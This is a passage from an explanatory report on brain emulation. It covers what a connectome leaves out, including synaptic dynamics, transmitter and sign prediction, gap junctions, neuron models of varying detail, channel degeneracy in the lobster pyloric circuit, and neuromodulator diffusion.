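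The table shows the results of these equations for connections A and B when five spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart. The two connections have the same number of sites and the same first response, and both time constants are 200 milliseconds in each.

| Mean response (mV) | Spike 1 | Spike 2 | Spike 3 | Spike 4 | Spike 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection A ($p$ = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
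| Connection B ($p$ = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4.05 |

Connection A releases half its vesicles on the first spike and has few left by the fourth. Connection B releases so few that facilitation outweighs depletion for most of the train. By the fifth spike, B is more than eight times as strong as A. A model with a fixed weight of 0.5 mV would give both connections a total of 2.5 mV over the five spikes, which is nearly twice the correct value for A and about 40% too low for B. This error is hard to spot in single-spike tests but appears as soon as firing rates rise.

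*Short-term plasticity at retinogeniculate synapses depends on synaptic strength* (2026) describes recordings from the synapses that carry signals from the eye to relay neurons deeper in the brain. Weak synapses facilitated, while strong ones depressed markedly. The recordings suggest that strong synapses depress because they have a higher release probability and because their receptors temporarily stop responding. Strong synapses therefore dominate the relay neuron when the retinal cells fire only a few spikes, but their advantage shrinks as firing continues, a shift that no single set of fixed weights could reproduce.

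The simplest measure of short-term dynamics is the paired-pulse ratio, the second response divided by the first. It is 0.8 for A and 1.65 for B. According to *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute*, recording from two connected neurons is the gold standard, but it usually covers only one or a few of a cell's inputs. The researchers instead recorded from one neuron in mouse cortex and stimulated what were probably single axons at many places around it.

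The dynamics seem to depend on cell type. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* reports that they vary with the class of the receiving cell at excitatory synapses and with the class of the sending cell at inhibitory synapses. A modeller could therefore measure a sample of each class and reuse the values. Reusing values from another species is riskier, because excitatory connections in the upper layers of human cortex mostly depress and recover very fast, while the equivalent rodent connections can facilitate or depress.

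### What a synapse's size shows

Nobody can record from every synapse in a brain, so modellers would like to estimate their strength from images. The best direct evidence that this can work comes from *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), in which Holler, Köstinger and colleagues found that strength rose linearly with synapse size. They recorded from connected pairs of pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex and measured the response in one cell to spikes in the other. They then located every likely contact between the two cells with a light microscope and imaged it with an electron microscope.

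Their analysis of the fluctuations also showed that synapses have at least 2.7 release sites on average. According to the University of Zurich's announcement of the work, the conventional view was that a synapse could release only one vesicle per spike. The synapse count in a cortical connectome therefore underestimates $N$, and a modeller who uses it as $N$ will simulate a connection that is noisier and fails more often than the real one.

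Other work suggests why size is informative. *Variability in the Munc13-1 content of excitatory release sites* collects evidence that the number of release sites, $N$, grows in proportion to a synapse's area. In cultured hippocampal neurons, the number of clusters of Munc13-1, a protein that prepares vesicles for release, rose with $N$ but was unrelated to each site's release probability. *Nano-organization of synapses defines synaptic release properties at cortical neuron dendritic spines* adds that larger spines can coordinate the release of several vesicles, which further increases their responses.

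If this holds generally, an image gives a fair estimate of $N$ and a poor one of $p$. This is a problem because $p$ caused all the divergence between A and B. *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses* (Branco, Marra and Staras, 2010) notes that release probability is hard to measure directly at single synapses. Its method labels vesicles with a fluorescent dye, then converts the dye into a stain visible under an electron microscope. This links a synapse's release to its anatomy, but only if someone prepares the living tissue beforehand, and an ordinary connectome contains no such label.

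The linear rule also has exceptions. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* reports that, in young animals, the response of a giant synapse in the auditory pathway grew with contact area raised to the power 0.35, close to a cube root. Doubling the area would increase the response by only 27%, compared with 100% under a linear rule. We can infer little about cortex from a synapse this unusual, but the exception is reason enough to check the rule in each main class of synapse before relying on it.

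### Predicting the transmitter from images

A synapse's size doesn't show whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In mammals, experts can often tell from the synapse's appearance, but in insects people can't do this consistently. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues trained a neural network to do it instead (*Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, 2024).

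The transmitter was known for only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 cell types in the fly's central brain. Eckstein and colleagues collected 356 types whose transmitter was well supported by genetic or antibody labelling, and found cells of those types in two sets of electron-microscope images. The whole-brain images included 3,025 of these neurons, with more than 211,000 release sites. For each site, the network received a cube of image 640 nanometres across and predicted one of six transmitters: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, serotonin, dopamine or octopamine.

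The network was right for 87% of release sites on average in a test on 185 neurons outside its training data, which had about 40,000 sites. Taking the most common prediction across each neuron's sites gave the right answer for 94% of neurons. In the second set of images, from the hemibrain, the figures were 78% and 91%. Accuracy stayed high when the test cells came from different brain regions or developmental lineages than the training cells, so the network was probably using the synapse's appearance and not its surroundings.

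Voting improves accuracy less than it would if mistakes at different sites were independent. In that case, a vote among 31 sites at 87% accuracy would be wrong for fewer than one neuron in a million. The actual error rate was about one in 17, so the mistakes cluster in particular cells. The mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which use acetylcholine, were classified as dopamine neurons, and many sensory neurons that use acetylcholine were classified as serotonin neurons. Serotonin was the least accurate class, with only 33% of the known serotonin cell types classified correctly in FlyWire.

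The damage from a wrong transmitter label depends on which sign the modeller gives each transmitter. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* treats acetylcholine and dopamine as positive, and GABA, glutamate, serotonin and octopamine as negative. Under that scheme, the error in the Kenyon cells is harmless because both labels are positive. But a sensory neuron wrongly labelled as serotonergic would inhibit every cell it should excite, and the model could lose a whole sensory pathway. Modellers should check the input neurons' labels by hand before running the model.

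### The same transmitter can excite or inhibit

Even a perfect transmitter label would not determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target, because the receptor matters too. Fenyves, Szilágyi and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data*, cite the worm neuron AIY, which releases acetylcholine onto two partners, exciting RIB and inhibiting AIZ.

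Fenyves and colleagues predicted signs across the worm connectome by matching each sender's transmitter to the receptor genes active in the receiving cell. They checked their predictions against 12 connections whose signs other researchers had measured. Predictions from the transmitter alone were wrong for six of them, while predictions that also used the receptor genes were wrong for one. Twelve connections is a small sample, but the difference is large. They estimate that 30% of the worm's acetylcholine synapses are inhibitory.

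The receptor data also have weaknesses. The method gave a result for 73% of synapses, but almost a quarter of those results were "complex", meaning the receiving cell's genes allow both excitation and inhibition. Gene activity shows which receptors a cell can make but not which synapses they sit at. The functions assigned to the genes can also be wrong. *A Novel and Functionally Diverse Class of Acetylcholine-Gated Ion Channels* explains that three of the genes Fenyves and colleagues listed as GABA receptors respond to other chemicals. Two respond to acetylcholine and choline, and one responds to the family of chemicals that includes dopamine and serotonin.

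*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) avoids the problem by taking only the list of connections from the worm's connectome and estimating their signs and strengths from recorded brain activity. This is reasonable for the model's 15 core neurons, but the signs then depend on the recordings, so they can't be used as an independent check on the model.

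Flies also use glutamate both to excite and to inhibit. Their motor neurons release it to excite muscles, while the model in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* treats it as inhibitory in the brain. The sign of most fly connections in current models is therefore an informed guess based on what each transmitter usually does.

Researchers can test individual guesses. *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes eight neurons that contact the giant fibres, the large cells that trigger a fly's escape jump. Antibody staining showed that the eight neurons use acetylcholine. Activating them with light made the giant fibres more excitable, as the wiring and the transmitter had suggested. The same two steps would work for other cell types, one at a time.

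### Electrical synapses

At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, the current depends on the difference between the two cells' voltages:

$$I_{j \to i} = g_{\text{gap}}\,(V_j - V_i)$$

The current flows whether or not the cells are spiking, and it pulls their voltages together. The network equation needs a term like this for every pair of cells that share a junction.

The two membranes at an electrical synapse, or gap junction, come within 2 to 3 nanometres of each other, which is too close for most connectome images to show reliably. FlyWire's images have a resolution of 4 nanometres across each slice and 40 nanometres from slice to slice. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that higher resolution might help, but that nobody knows how small a working electrical synapse can be, so perhaps no current electron-microscope method could find them all. An alternative is to label the channel protein.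 *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* demonstrates this for a gap-junction protein in astrocytes, which are support cells, not neurons. Mapping the junctions between neurons would require labels for the proteins that neurons use.

A labelling study of the fly brain, described in the Max Planck Society's *The dark matter of the brain*, found electrical synapses in almost every region, though not in every neuron. When the researchers switched them off in the visual system, the affected cells responded much more weakly to some stimuli, and some cell types became unstable and began to oscillate on their own. A model built from FlyWire alone has no electrical synapses, so it might become unstable in the same way while running unattended.

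Behavioural experiments show that flies depend on electrical synapses as well. Frighetto, Dombrovski and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical synapses mediate visual approach behavior*, found that flies need electrical synapses in a visual cell type called LC17 to track objects in flight. *Cell body clustering drives gap junction-mediated synchronous activity in command neurons* (2026) examines four neurons that make a fly walk backwards. Their cell bodies touch and share gap junctions, which let them fire together. When the researchers disrupted this contact, activating the neurons no longer drove backward movement properly, and the effect did not depend on the cells' chemical synapses. A connectome that lists only chemical synapses would not show this mechanism.

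The strongest causal evidence is from the worm, whose connectome does include gap junctions. Under harsh conditions, young worms enter a resistant stage called the dauer, in which they back away from unpleasant stimuli for less time than adults do. In *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, Choe, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared the relevant circuit at the two stages and found extra gap junctions in the dauer. They fitted a simple model to the activity of AVB, a neuron in that circuit. The model explained 81% of the variation with all the known connections, but only 60% when they removed one gap junction and refitted everything else. They then built that junction into adult worms by adding a mammalian channel protein, and the adults' retreats became as short as a dauer's.

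Finding a gap junction doesn't establish its conductance, which varies between cell types. *Functional Properties of Dendritic Gap Junctions in Cerebellar Golgi Cells* reports a mean of 0.94 nanosiemens per junction in one type of inhibitory neuron and cites values as low as 0.04 nanosiemens in another cell type. The researchers counted about 341 channels per junction, but the measured conductance matched only about 63 open channels. An estimate based on even a perfect channel count would therefore have been about five times too high.

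Some gap junctions pass current in only one direction. *Antidromic-rectifying gap junctions amplify chemical transmission at functionally mixed electrical-chemical synapses* describes worm junctions that pass current only from a motor neuron back to the command neuron that drives it. The equation above would be wrong for these junctions. *Synaptic and cellular organization of layer 1* reports recordings from 1,568 pairs of rat cortical neurons, 82 of which were connected by gap junctions. All of those junctions passed current equally well both ways, and on average a 10 mV change in one cell changed the other's voltage by about 0.5 mV. An electron micrograph doesn't show which kind a junction is.

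### Synapse count as a stand-in for weight

Because so much is unknown, many fly modellers follow the 2024 whole-fly model and multiply every signed synapse count by the same constant. This shortcut is more accurate than it sounds, at least among inputs of the same type to the same cell.

The fly's escape circuit is a good test of whether synapse number affects a neuron's response. Visual neurons called LC4 respond to approaching objects, and the number of synapses they make on certain descending neurons depends on which part of the visual field they cover. *Synaptic gradients transform object location to action* reports recordings from the descending neurons while dark discs expanded at different positions, and concludes that the differences in synapse number do affect the response. *Morphology and synapse topography optimize linear encoding of synapse numbers* (Moreno-Sanchez, Vasserman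 and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. In its detailed models of the descending neurons, the shape of the dendrites evens out the effects of near and distant synapses, so each synapse adds about the same amount.

Comparisons between cells are less reliable. *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit* shows that in the fly's smell system, cells with larger dendrites receive more synapses from each sensory neuron, which precisely offsets the weaker effect of each synapse in a larger cell. A simulation that used one global constant and gave all neurons the same electrical properties would include the extra synapses but not their weaker individual effects, so the larger cells would respond too strongly.

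Dividing each count by the receiving cell's total number of input synapses might correct part of this. *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* gives another reason to do so: as a young fly grows, its neurons gain synapses, but the share from each partner stays constant. Neither counts nor shares are guaranteed to predict a connection's strength, according to the same paper.

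In mammalian cortex, the number of synapses is a worse predictor of response strength. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes an experiment by Markram and colleagues on pairs of pyramidal neurons in rat cortex. Responses varied 20-fold between pairs but were only weakly related to the number of synapses or their position. Simulations suggested that differences in release probability, $p$, were the main cause. Holler and colleagues' result suggests that a modeller of cortex should at least add up synapse areas instead of counting synapses, but area would not reveal those differences in $p$ either.

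*Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (2025), the broadest recent test, compared the measured visual responses of 91 fly cell types with predictions from the connectome. The wiring predicted a cell's preferred pattern orientation well but predicted poorly how large an area of the visual field the cell responds to, because a few strong inputs have an outsized influence. The preferred orientation can be predicted correctly despite errors in the exact weights, as long as the right inputs are present, but the size of the area depends on how much each input counts.

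## How a neuron combines its inputs

An input's effect depends on the receiving neuron as well as on the synapse. A neuron's integration rule is the function that turns its inputs over time into its output. A connectome shows the shape of the neuron that carries out this rule, but not the ion channels in its membrane. Two neurons with the same inputs can respond quite differently if their channels differ.

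### Four levels of detail

The simplest model neuron is the firing-rate unit, which has no spikes. Its output is a firing rate $r$ that follows the summed input smoothly:

$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + F\Big(\sum_j w_j r_j - \theta\Big)$$

The curve $F$ is zero for weak input and rises as the input grows. Apart from its synapses, a firing-rate unit has three parameters: the time constant $\tau$, the threshold $\theta$ and the steepness of $F$. An experimenter can estimate them by counting a cell's spikes at several levels of injected current. The unit can't represent the timing of single spikes.

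The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron adds spikes. In electrical terms, its equation is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = g_L\,(E - V) + I(t)$$

where $C$ is the membrane's capacitance (the charge needed to change its voltage), $g_L$ is the conductance of the leak, $E$ is the resting voltage and $I(t)$ is the input current. The time constant $\tau$ is $C/g_L$. If each input adds an instant jump $w_j$, the voltage until the next spike is a sum of fading traces:

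$$V(t) = E + \sum_j w_j \sum_{t_j < t} e^{-(t-t_j)/\tau}$$

In a point neuron, the combined effect of inputs depends on when they arrive, but not on where their synapses are. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, two 5 mV inputs raise the voltage by 10 mV if they arrive together, but by only 6.8 mV if they arrive 20 milliseconds apart. The neuron has four values of its own: time constant, resting voltage, threshold and reset voltage.

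A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, named after the two physiologists who explained the spike of the squid's giant axon, replaces the fixed threshold with ion channels:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = \sum_k \bar{g}_k\, m_k^{p_k} h_k\,(E_k - V) + I(t)$$

Each $k$ is a kind of channel. Its maximal conductance $\bar{g}_k$ reflects how many of these channels the membrane contains, and the gates $m_k$ and $h_k$ move between 0 and 1 as the voltage changes. Spikes, bursts and pauses follow from these currents. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled lobster neurons with eight conductances each. The gates follow the same rules in every neuron, so a modeller need only measure those rules once for each kind of channel.

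All three models treat the cell as a single point. A compartment model represents its branches with the cable equation, which the neuroscientist Wilfrid Rall applied to dendrites, the branches that receive most inputs. If $V$ is the voltage relative to rest and $x$ is the distance along a branch, then

$$\tau_m\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} = \lambda^2\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2} - V, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{R_m}{R_a}\cdot\frac{d}{4}}$$

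Here $d$ is the branch's diameter, $R_m$ is the resistance of its membrane and $R_a$ is the resistance of the fluid inside. Synapses and channels add their own currents. To solve the equation, a computer divides the branch into short compartments and calculates the current between neighbours, which is proportional to their voltage difference.

Connectome images show the lengths and diameters of a neuron's dendrites, but not their electrical resistances or ion channels. The rat cortical cell model used in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) has 639 dendritic segments, each with 12 kinds of channel. If every segment had its own channel densities, there would be 7,668 densities to set. Modellers avoid this by assuming that each density is uniform or follows another simple pattern, such as changing steadily with distance from the cell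 body.

| Model | Values per neuron, excluding synapses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate unit | 3 | Firing rate at several input levels |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 | Voltage responses to injected current |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 9 in the lobster model (8 conductances and a capacitance) | Separate measurements of each channel's current |
| Compartment model | Up to 7,668 channel densities in the rat model, plus shape, resistances and capacitance | Cell shape, and recordings from dendrites as well as the cell body |

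Sharing values within cell types greatly reduces the work. The fly's central brain has about 7,000 types, so a point-neuron model with four values per type would need 28,000 values, and a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model with nine would need 63,000. A computer can handle this many values, but each one must be measured in a living cell or reliably predicted.

### Why place and timing matter

In the cable equation, the length $\lambda$ measures how far a steady voltage spreads. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, use a membrane resistance of 15,000 Ω·cm² and an internal resistance of 150 Ω·cm, which give a $\lambda$ of 0.5 millimetres for a branch one micrometre thick. On a long branch of this thickness, a steady voltage falls to 61% of its starting value after a quarter of a millimetre. Brief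 signals fade faster because some of their current charges the membrane along the way. An input near the tip of a dendrite therefore reaches the cell body smaller, later and more spread out than an identical input near the cell body.

The rest of the cell also affects the signal. Rall described this effect with the ratio of the dendrites' conductance to that of the cell body. Using the same membrane values for both cells, Shapira and colleagues calculated a ratio of 19.6 for a mouse cell and 40.2 for a larger human cell. The higher ratio makes voltages at the human cell body rise and fall faster. A modeller who knows the resistances can calculate this effect from the cell's shape, but a point neuron model leaves it out.

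The order of inputs matters because of these delays. If synapses along a branch become active from the tip towards the cell body, their signals tend to arrive together and add up. In the opposite order, signals from synapses near the cell body have begun to fade before the distant ones arrive.

Dendrites also amplify some combinations of inputs, mainly through the NMDA receptor, a receptor for the transmitter glutamate. At rest, a magnesium ion blocks its channel, and a rise in voltage drives the ion out. A standard formula for the unblocked share, at a typical magnesium concentration, is

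$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.28\,e^{-\gamma V}}$$

With the steepness used by Beniaguev and colleagues, $\gamma = 0.08$ per millivolt, the unblocked share of receptors rises from 1.3% at −70 mV to 12.7% at −40 mV. The force driving the current falls over the same range, but the current still grows more than fivefold. That current raises the voltage further, which unblocks more receptors. If enough of them have glutamate bound, this feedback produces an NMDA spike, a large local voltage rise that can last tens of milliseconds. Dendrites can also produce brief sodium spikes when many inputs reach a short stretch within a few milliseconds. They can produce longer calcium spikes as well.

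Suppose that each of two inputs raises the voltage of its branch by 12 mV, that a branch produces a 40 mV NMDA spike once its voltage has risen by 20 mV, and that a quarter of any local voltage change reaches the cell body. Suppose also that the cell fires if the voltage at the cell body rises by 8 mV.

| Position of the two inputs | Rise in each branch | Rise at the cell body | Does the cell fire? |
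|---|---|---|---|
| Same branch | 24 mV, which triggers a 40 mV spike | 10 mV | Yes |
| Different branches | 12 mV in each | 6 mV | No |

A point neuron can't reproduce both rows. If each input has a weight of 3 mV, the neuron never fires, and if the weight is above 4 mV, it fires in both cases. Two inputs on the same branch must also arrive close together to trigger the spike, within about 6 milliseconds if the branch's voltage fades with a time constant of 15 milliseconds. A simulation that includes such effects needs the position of every synapse as well as the matrix of counts.

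Real cells may combine several such operations. Shapira and colleagues describe a model of a human cortical cell in which some branches respond only to inputs that arrive together, while the main upper dendrite responds to either of two input pathways but not to both at once. They report that the human cell model could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at the same time, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

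### Copying one neuron with an artificial network

Beniaguev and colleagues measured the complexity of a neuron's integration rule by finding how large an artificial network must be to copy it. They fed random input spikes to their detailed model of a rat cortical cell and recorded its voltage and output spikes. They then trained networks of different sizes to predict that output with millisecond precision from the same inputs.

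A single artificial unit was enough to fit a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but the detailed cell needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. With the NMDA current removed from the cell, a newly trained network with one layer of 128 units fit equally well. Even without NMDA receptors, the cell was therefore more complicated than a point neuron, but these receptors accounted for most of the extra depth. For a single branch with nine synapses, four units were enough, and one of them responded best to inputs that ran from the tip inwards.

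A point neuron evidently can't reproduce this cell's output to the millisecond, and a model of cortex without NMDA receptors omits the main reason. A seven-layer network isn't necessarily equivalent to a real neuron, however. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound because a smaller network that they didn't find might do as well. The cell they copied was itself a model, and random inputs may exercise abilities that a living brain rarely uses. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the researchers' own institute, leaves open which of these abilities the brain uses.

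Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same cell with a much smaller network, whose internal variables fade at different rates, as many quantities in a real neuron do. It had about 53,000 trainable parameters, compared with roughly 10 million for the seven-layer network. A version that first summed neighbouring synapses, much as a dendritic branch does, needed only about 8,000. But a point neuron still isn't enough to reproduce the cell. The smaller network needed between 10 and 20 internal variables, where a point neuron has one, and it became much less accurate when Spieler and colleagues simplified how it combined inputs.

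How simple a neuron appears also depends on how accuracy is measured. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel, 2023) studied a detailed model of a cell from the hippocampus, with inputs like those it would receive as an animal ran around a track. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in voltage at the cell body, about as much as deeper networks did. However, its largest errors came near the firing threshold, where it missed small voltage bumps caused by sodium spikes in the dendrites. Those bumps strongly influenced when the cell fired.

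Kim and colleagues also found that a common score for spike prediction did not show how much these bumps matter, because moments without spikes dominate the score. A cell that fires twice a second is silent in 998 of every 1,000 milliseconds. A copy that wrongly predicts a spike in only 0.2% of the silent milliseconds adds as many false spikes as there are real ones. In a network, each false spike would reach every cell downstream, so a copy that scores very well could still work poorly in a simulation that has to run by itself.

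These copies save computing time. Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model. But the copies don't reduce the measurements needed, because the network is trained on the compartment model's output and reproduces any errors in that model's channels.

A connectome might help a modeller decide which cells need a detailed model. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained a three-layer network with a fixed architecture on each of 24 cell models and treated poor predictions as a sign of complexity. Total dendritic area explained 74% of the differences in complexity between cells, and four features of shape together explained 88%. All of these features are visible in images. But every cell model had the same passive membrane properties, so the comparison couldn't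 show how much natural variation in those properties matters. The steepness and strength of the NMDA response also contributed to complexity, and neither is visible in images.

### Many channel settings, one rhythm

Measuring every channel exactly might be unnecessary if many combinations produce the same behaviour. Prinz and colleagues tested this on the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements of the lobster's stomach. Three kinds of neuron in the circuit fire bursts in a fixed order.

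They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron, with different channel conductances, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About 20% produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, they compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature fell within the natural range.

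The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of the chosen neurons. Most synapses could be absent, weak or extremely strong, but one had to be weak in almost every working circuit. Two circuits with nearly the same rhythm differed by at least a factor of three in every conductance that Prinz and colleagues compared. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) reports similar variation in a different kind of model. In a set of circuits with very similar rhythms, 7 of 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

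Rough values may not be good enough. Almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test, even though Prinz and colleagues had selected neurons that behaved realistically in isolation. A value can vary widely only if other values vary with it, so a modeller who took each conductance from a different working circuit could easily end up with a circuit that fails.

Averages can fail for the same reason. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) generated 2,000 model neurons with random conductances and selected the 164 that fired one spike per burst. They then built a model neuron with the average conductances of those 164, and it fired three. The table gives the two most important conductances, in millisiemens per square centimetre.

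| Neuron | Sodium | Potassium (delayed rectifier) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough potassium current to bring the voltage back down after the first and enough sodium current to start another. Nearly all the one-spike neurons had a low value for at least one of the two. A neuron with their average values had a moderate amount of both, so it fired again. Even among neurons within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired a single spike per burst. Averaging worked for the neurons that fired several spikes, but a list of means and standard deviations doesn't show when it will fail.

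The lobster work therefore shows that a simulation can produce a normal rhythm without the exact values of a particular animal, as long as its values work together. The safest way to get such a set is to measure all the values in a single cell.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulations can settle how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues point out that fewer of their circuits might pass if they also had to work under different neuromodulators, which alter the channels. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* adds that disturbances can expose differences between circuits that otherwise look identical. An unsupervised run will involve many conditions that the modeller didn't test, so matching one normal rhythm is weak evidence that the values are good enough.

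Errors in channels may also do more harm than errors in synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that, in simulations of the pyloric circuit from 100 different starting sets of values, the rhythm tolerated changes in synaptic strength better than changes in the neurons' own channels. A small rhythmic circuit is a special case, but if the result holds in other circuits, a project that measures only wiring and synapses would lack the channel data to which its simulation is more sensitive.

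### Measuring cells, and predicting the rest

Patch-clamp recording is the standard way to measure a neuron's electrical behaviour. The experimenter presses a fine glass pipette against a living cell until the membrane seals to it, then breaks through to the inside. Injecting current in steps lets the experimenter measure the values used in a point-neuron model. To measure one type of channel, the experimenter holds the voltage fixed, blocks other types with drugs and records the current. Thin dendrites are much harder to record from than cell bodies, so the channel densities along them are the least certain part of most compartment models.

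Experimenters record from one cell at a time, so modellers again have to apply values measured in some cells to others of the same type. Patch-seq helps connect the recordings to cell types. After recording, the experimenter draws the cell's contents into the pipette and sequences its RNA, which shows which genes were active. Someone who has only gene-activity data from another cell can then look up the electrical behaviour of its closest match.

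A neuron's type predicts its firing pattern better than it predicts its channels. In mammalian cortex, inhibitory cells that contain the protein parvalbumin typically fire fast trains of brief spikes, while many other classes slow down during a long stimulus. But when Golowasch and colleagues recorded the same identified neuron, of a kind with a stereotyped firing pattern, in 22 crabs, they found that three potassium conductances each varied about three- to fourfold. As with receptors, measuring gene activity through RNA doesn't show how many channels are in the membrane or where they sit.

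This suggests copying all the values from one well-measured cell of each type instead of averaging across the type. Channels, like synapses, differ between species. Shapira and colleagues note that the h-channel is prominent in the dendrites of certain human cortical cells but not in those of the equivalent mouse cells. In a model of the human cell, the channel helped inputs with a slow rhythm reach the cell body.

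### Neurons that don't spike

Most neurons in the worm *C. elegans* don't fire ordinary spikes. Their voltage moves up and down smoothly, and they release more or less transmitter accordingly. Many cells in the early stages of the fly's visual system also work this way. In place of a threshold and reset, the model needs a curve that converts voltage into transmitter release. Prinz and colleagues used a suitable one for the lobster's synapses:

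$$s(V) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(V_{\text{half}} - V)/\Delta}}$$

where $s$ is the level of synaptic activation that a steady voltage $V$ in the sending cell eventually produces. With their values of −35 mV for the midpoint $V_{\text{half}}$ and 5 mV for $\Delta$, raising the sending cell's voltage from −40 to −30 mV increases the activation from 27% to 73%. A spiking model would transmit nothing at either voltage if its threshold were higher. The 2024 fly model gave every neuron the same threshold, so it forced graded cells to spike.

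The worm has few neurons to measure, but reusing one neuron's values for others would save little work. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book extract published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung writes that the worm's roughly 300 neurons fall into about 100 types. Nearly every left-right pair may therefore need its own model. Seung adds that worm neurons are harder to record from than mouse or even human neurons. This is one reason there is still no complete simulation of the worm, decades after its wiring diagram was completed.

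### Simple or detailed neurons

Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate cortex. In 2009, he dismissed an IBM simulation, advertised as the size of a cat's brain, because its neurons were too simple. Blue Brain's own neurons had hundreds of compartments each. In the extract, Seung agreed that these were realistic but argued that simple models that add up weighted inputs approximate many neurons well, though they fail badly for some. His main complaint was that Blue Brain had no cortical connectome and connected its neurons largely at random. He thought a simulation needs both the connectome and a model of each neuron type, and expected the connectome to contain most of the information in a human brain.

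The best evidence for simple neuron models is now the success of the 2024 fly model, which used identical point neurons. It may have succeeded partly because of the shape of fly cells, such as the descending neurons whose dendrites even out the effects of near and distant synapses. Adding up all the inputs works less well for a cell such as CT1.

The evidence favours modelling cortical cells in more detail. Besides the work on copying neurons, *What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports that a model of a single cortical cell became much worse at demanding tasks when the researchers removed its dendritic amplification or collapsed its branches. These results show what a cell can do when someone sets its inputs to suit a task, but not how often a cortical circuit depends on that ability.

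Designers of artificial networks can make up for simpler neurons by using more of them. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes a trade-off in which the best result for a fixed budget lies between many very simple neurons and a few very complex ones. A bottom-up simulation can't make up for overly simple neurons by adding more, because the connectome fixes the number of neurons.

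The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats the amount of biological detail needed as an unresolved question. A modeller could investigate it for a given brain by simulating the same wiring with point neurons and then with detailed ones, and comparing both versions with recordings from the animal. The comparison would need to include long runs and unfamiliar inputs, since the two versions could agree on a brief, familiar response and still diverge later. Four values per neuron may be enough where the versions continue to agree, but someone has to measure the ion channels where they don't.

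## Chemical signals that travel outside synapses

Neuromodulators, the $M$ in the network equation, are one reason the properties of a neuron's synapses and ion channels change over time. A wiring diagram doesn't show which cells these chemicals reach, since many of those cells have no synapse with the cell that released them.

### Release, spread and receptors

Many neuromodulators are monoamines, small molecules such as dopamine and serotonin. Others are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that cells cut from larger proteins. Hormones are signals that travel through the blood or another body fluid. Some substances play two roles, such as oxytocin, which is a hormone in the blood and a neuropeptide in the brain.

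Neurons pack neuropeptides and some monoamines into the large, dark-cored vesicles that electron micrographs show. These vesicles can empty far from any synapse, even from a dendrite. The contents then diffuse through the fluid between cells until they bind to a receptor, enzymes break them down or cells absorb them. The typical time to diffuse a distance $x$ is

$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{6D}$$

where $D$ is the diffusion coefficient. With a $D$ of 50 square micrometres per second, a plausible value for a small peptide in brain tissue, a molecule takes about 0.3 seconds to cover 10 micrometres, 33 seconds to cover 100 micrometres and nearly an hour to cover a millimetre. Diffusion is therefore fast between neighbouring cells and very slow across a large brain, while hormones cover long distances by moving with the blood.

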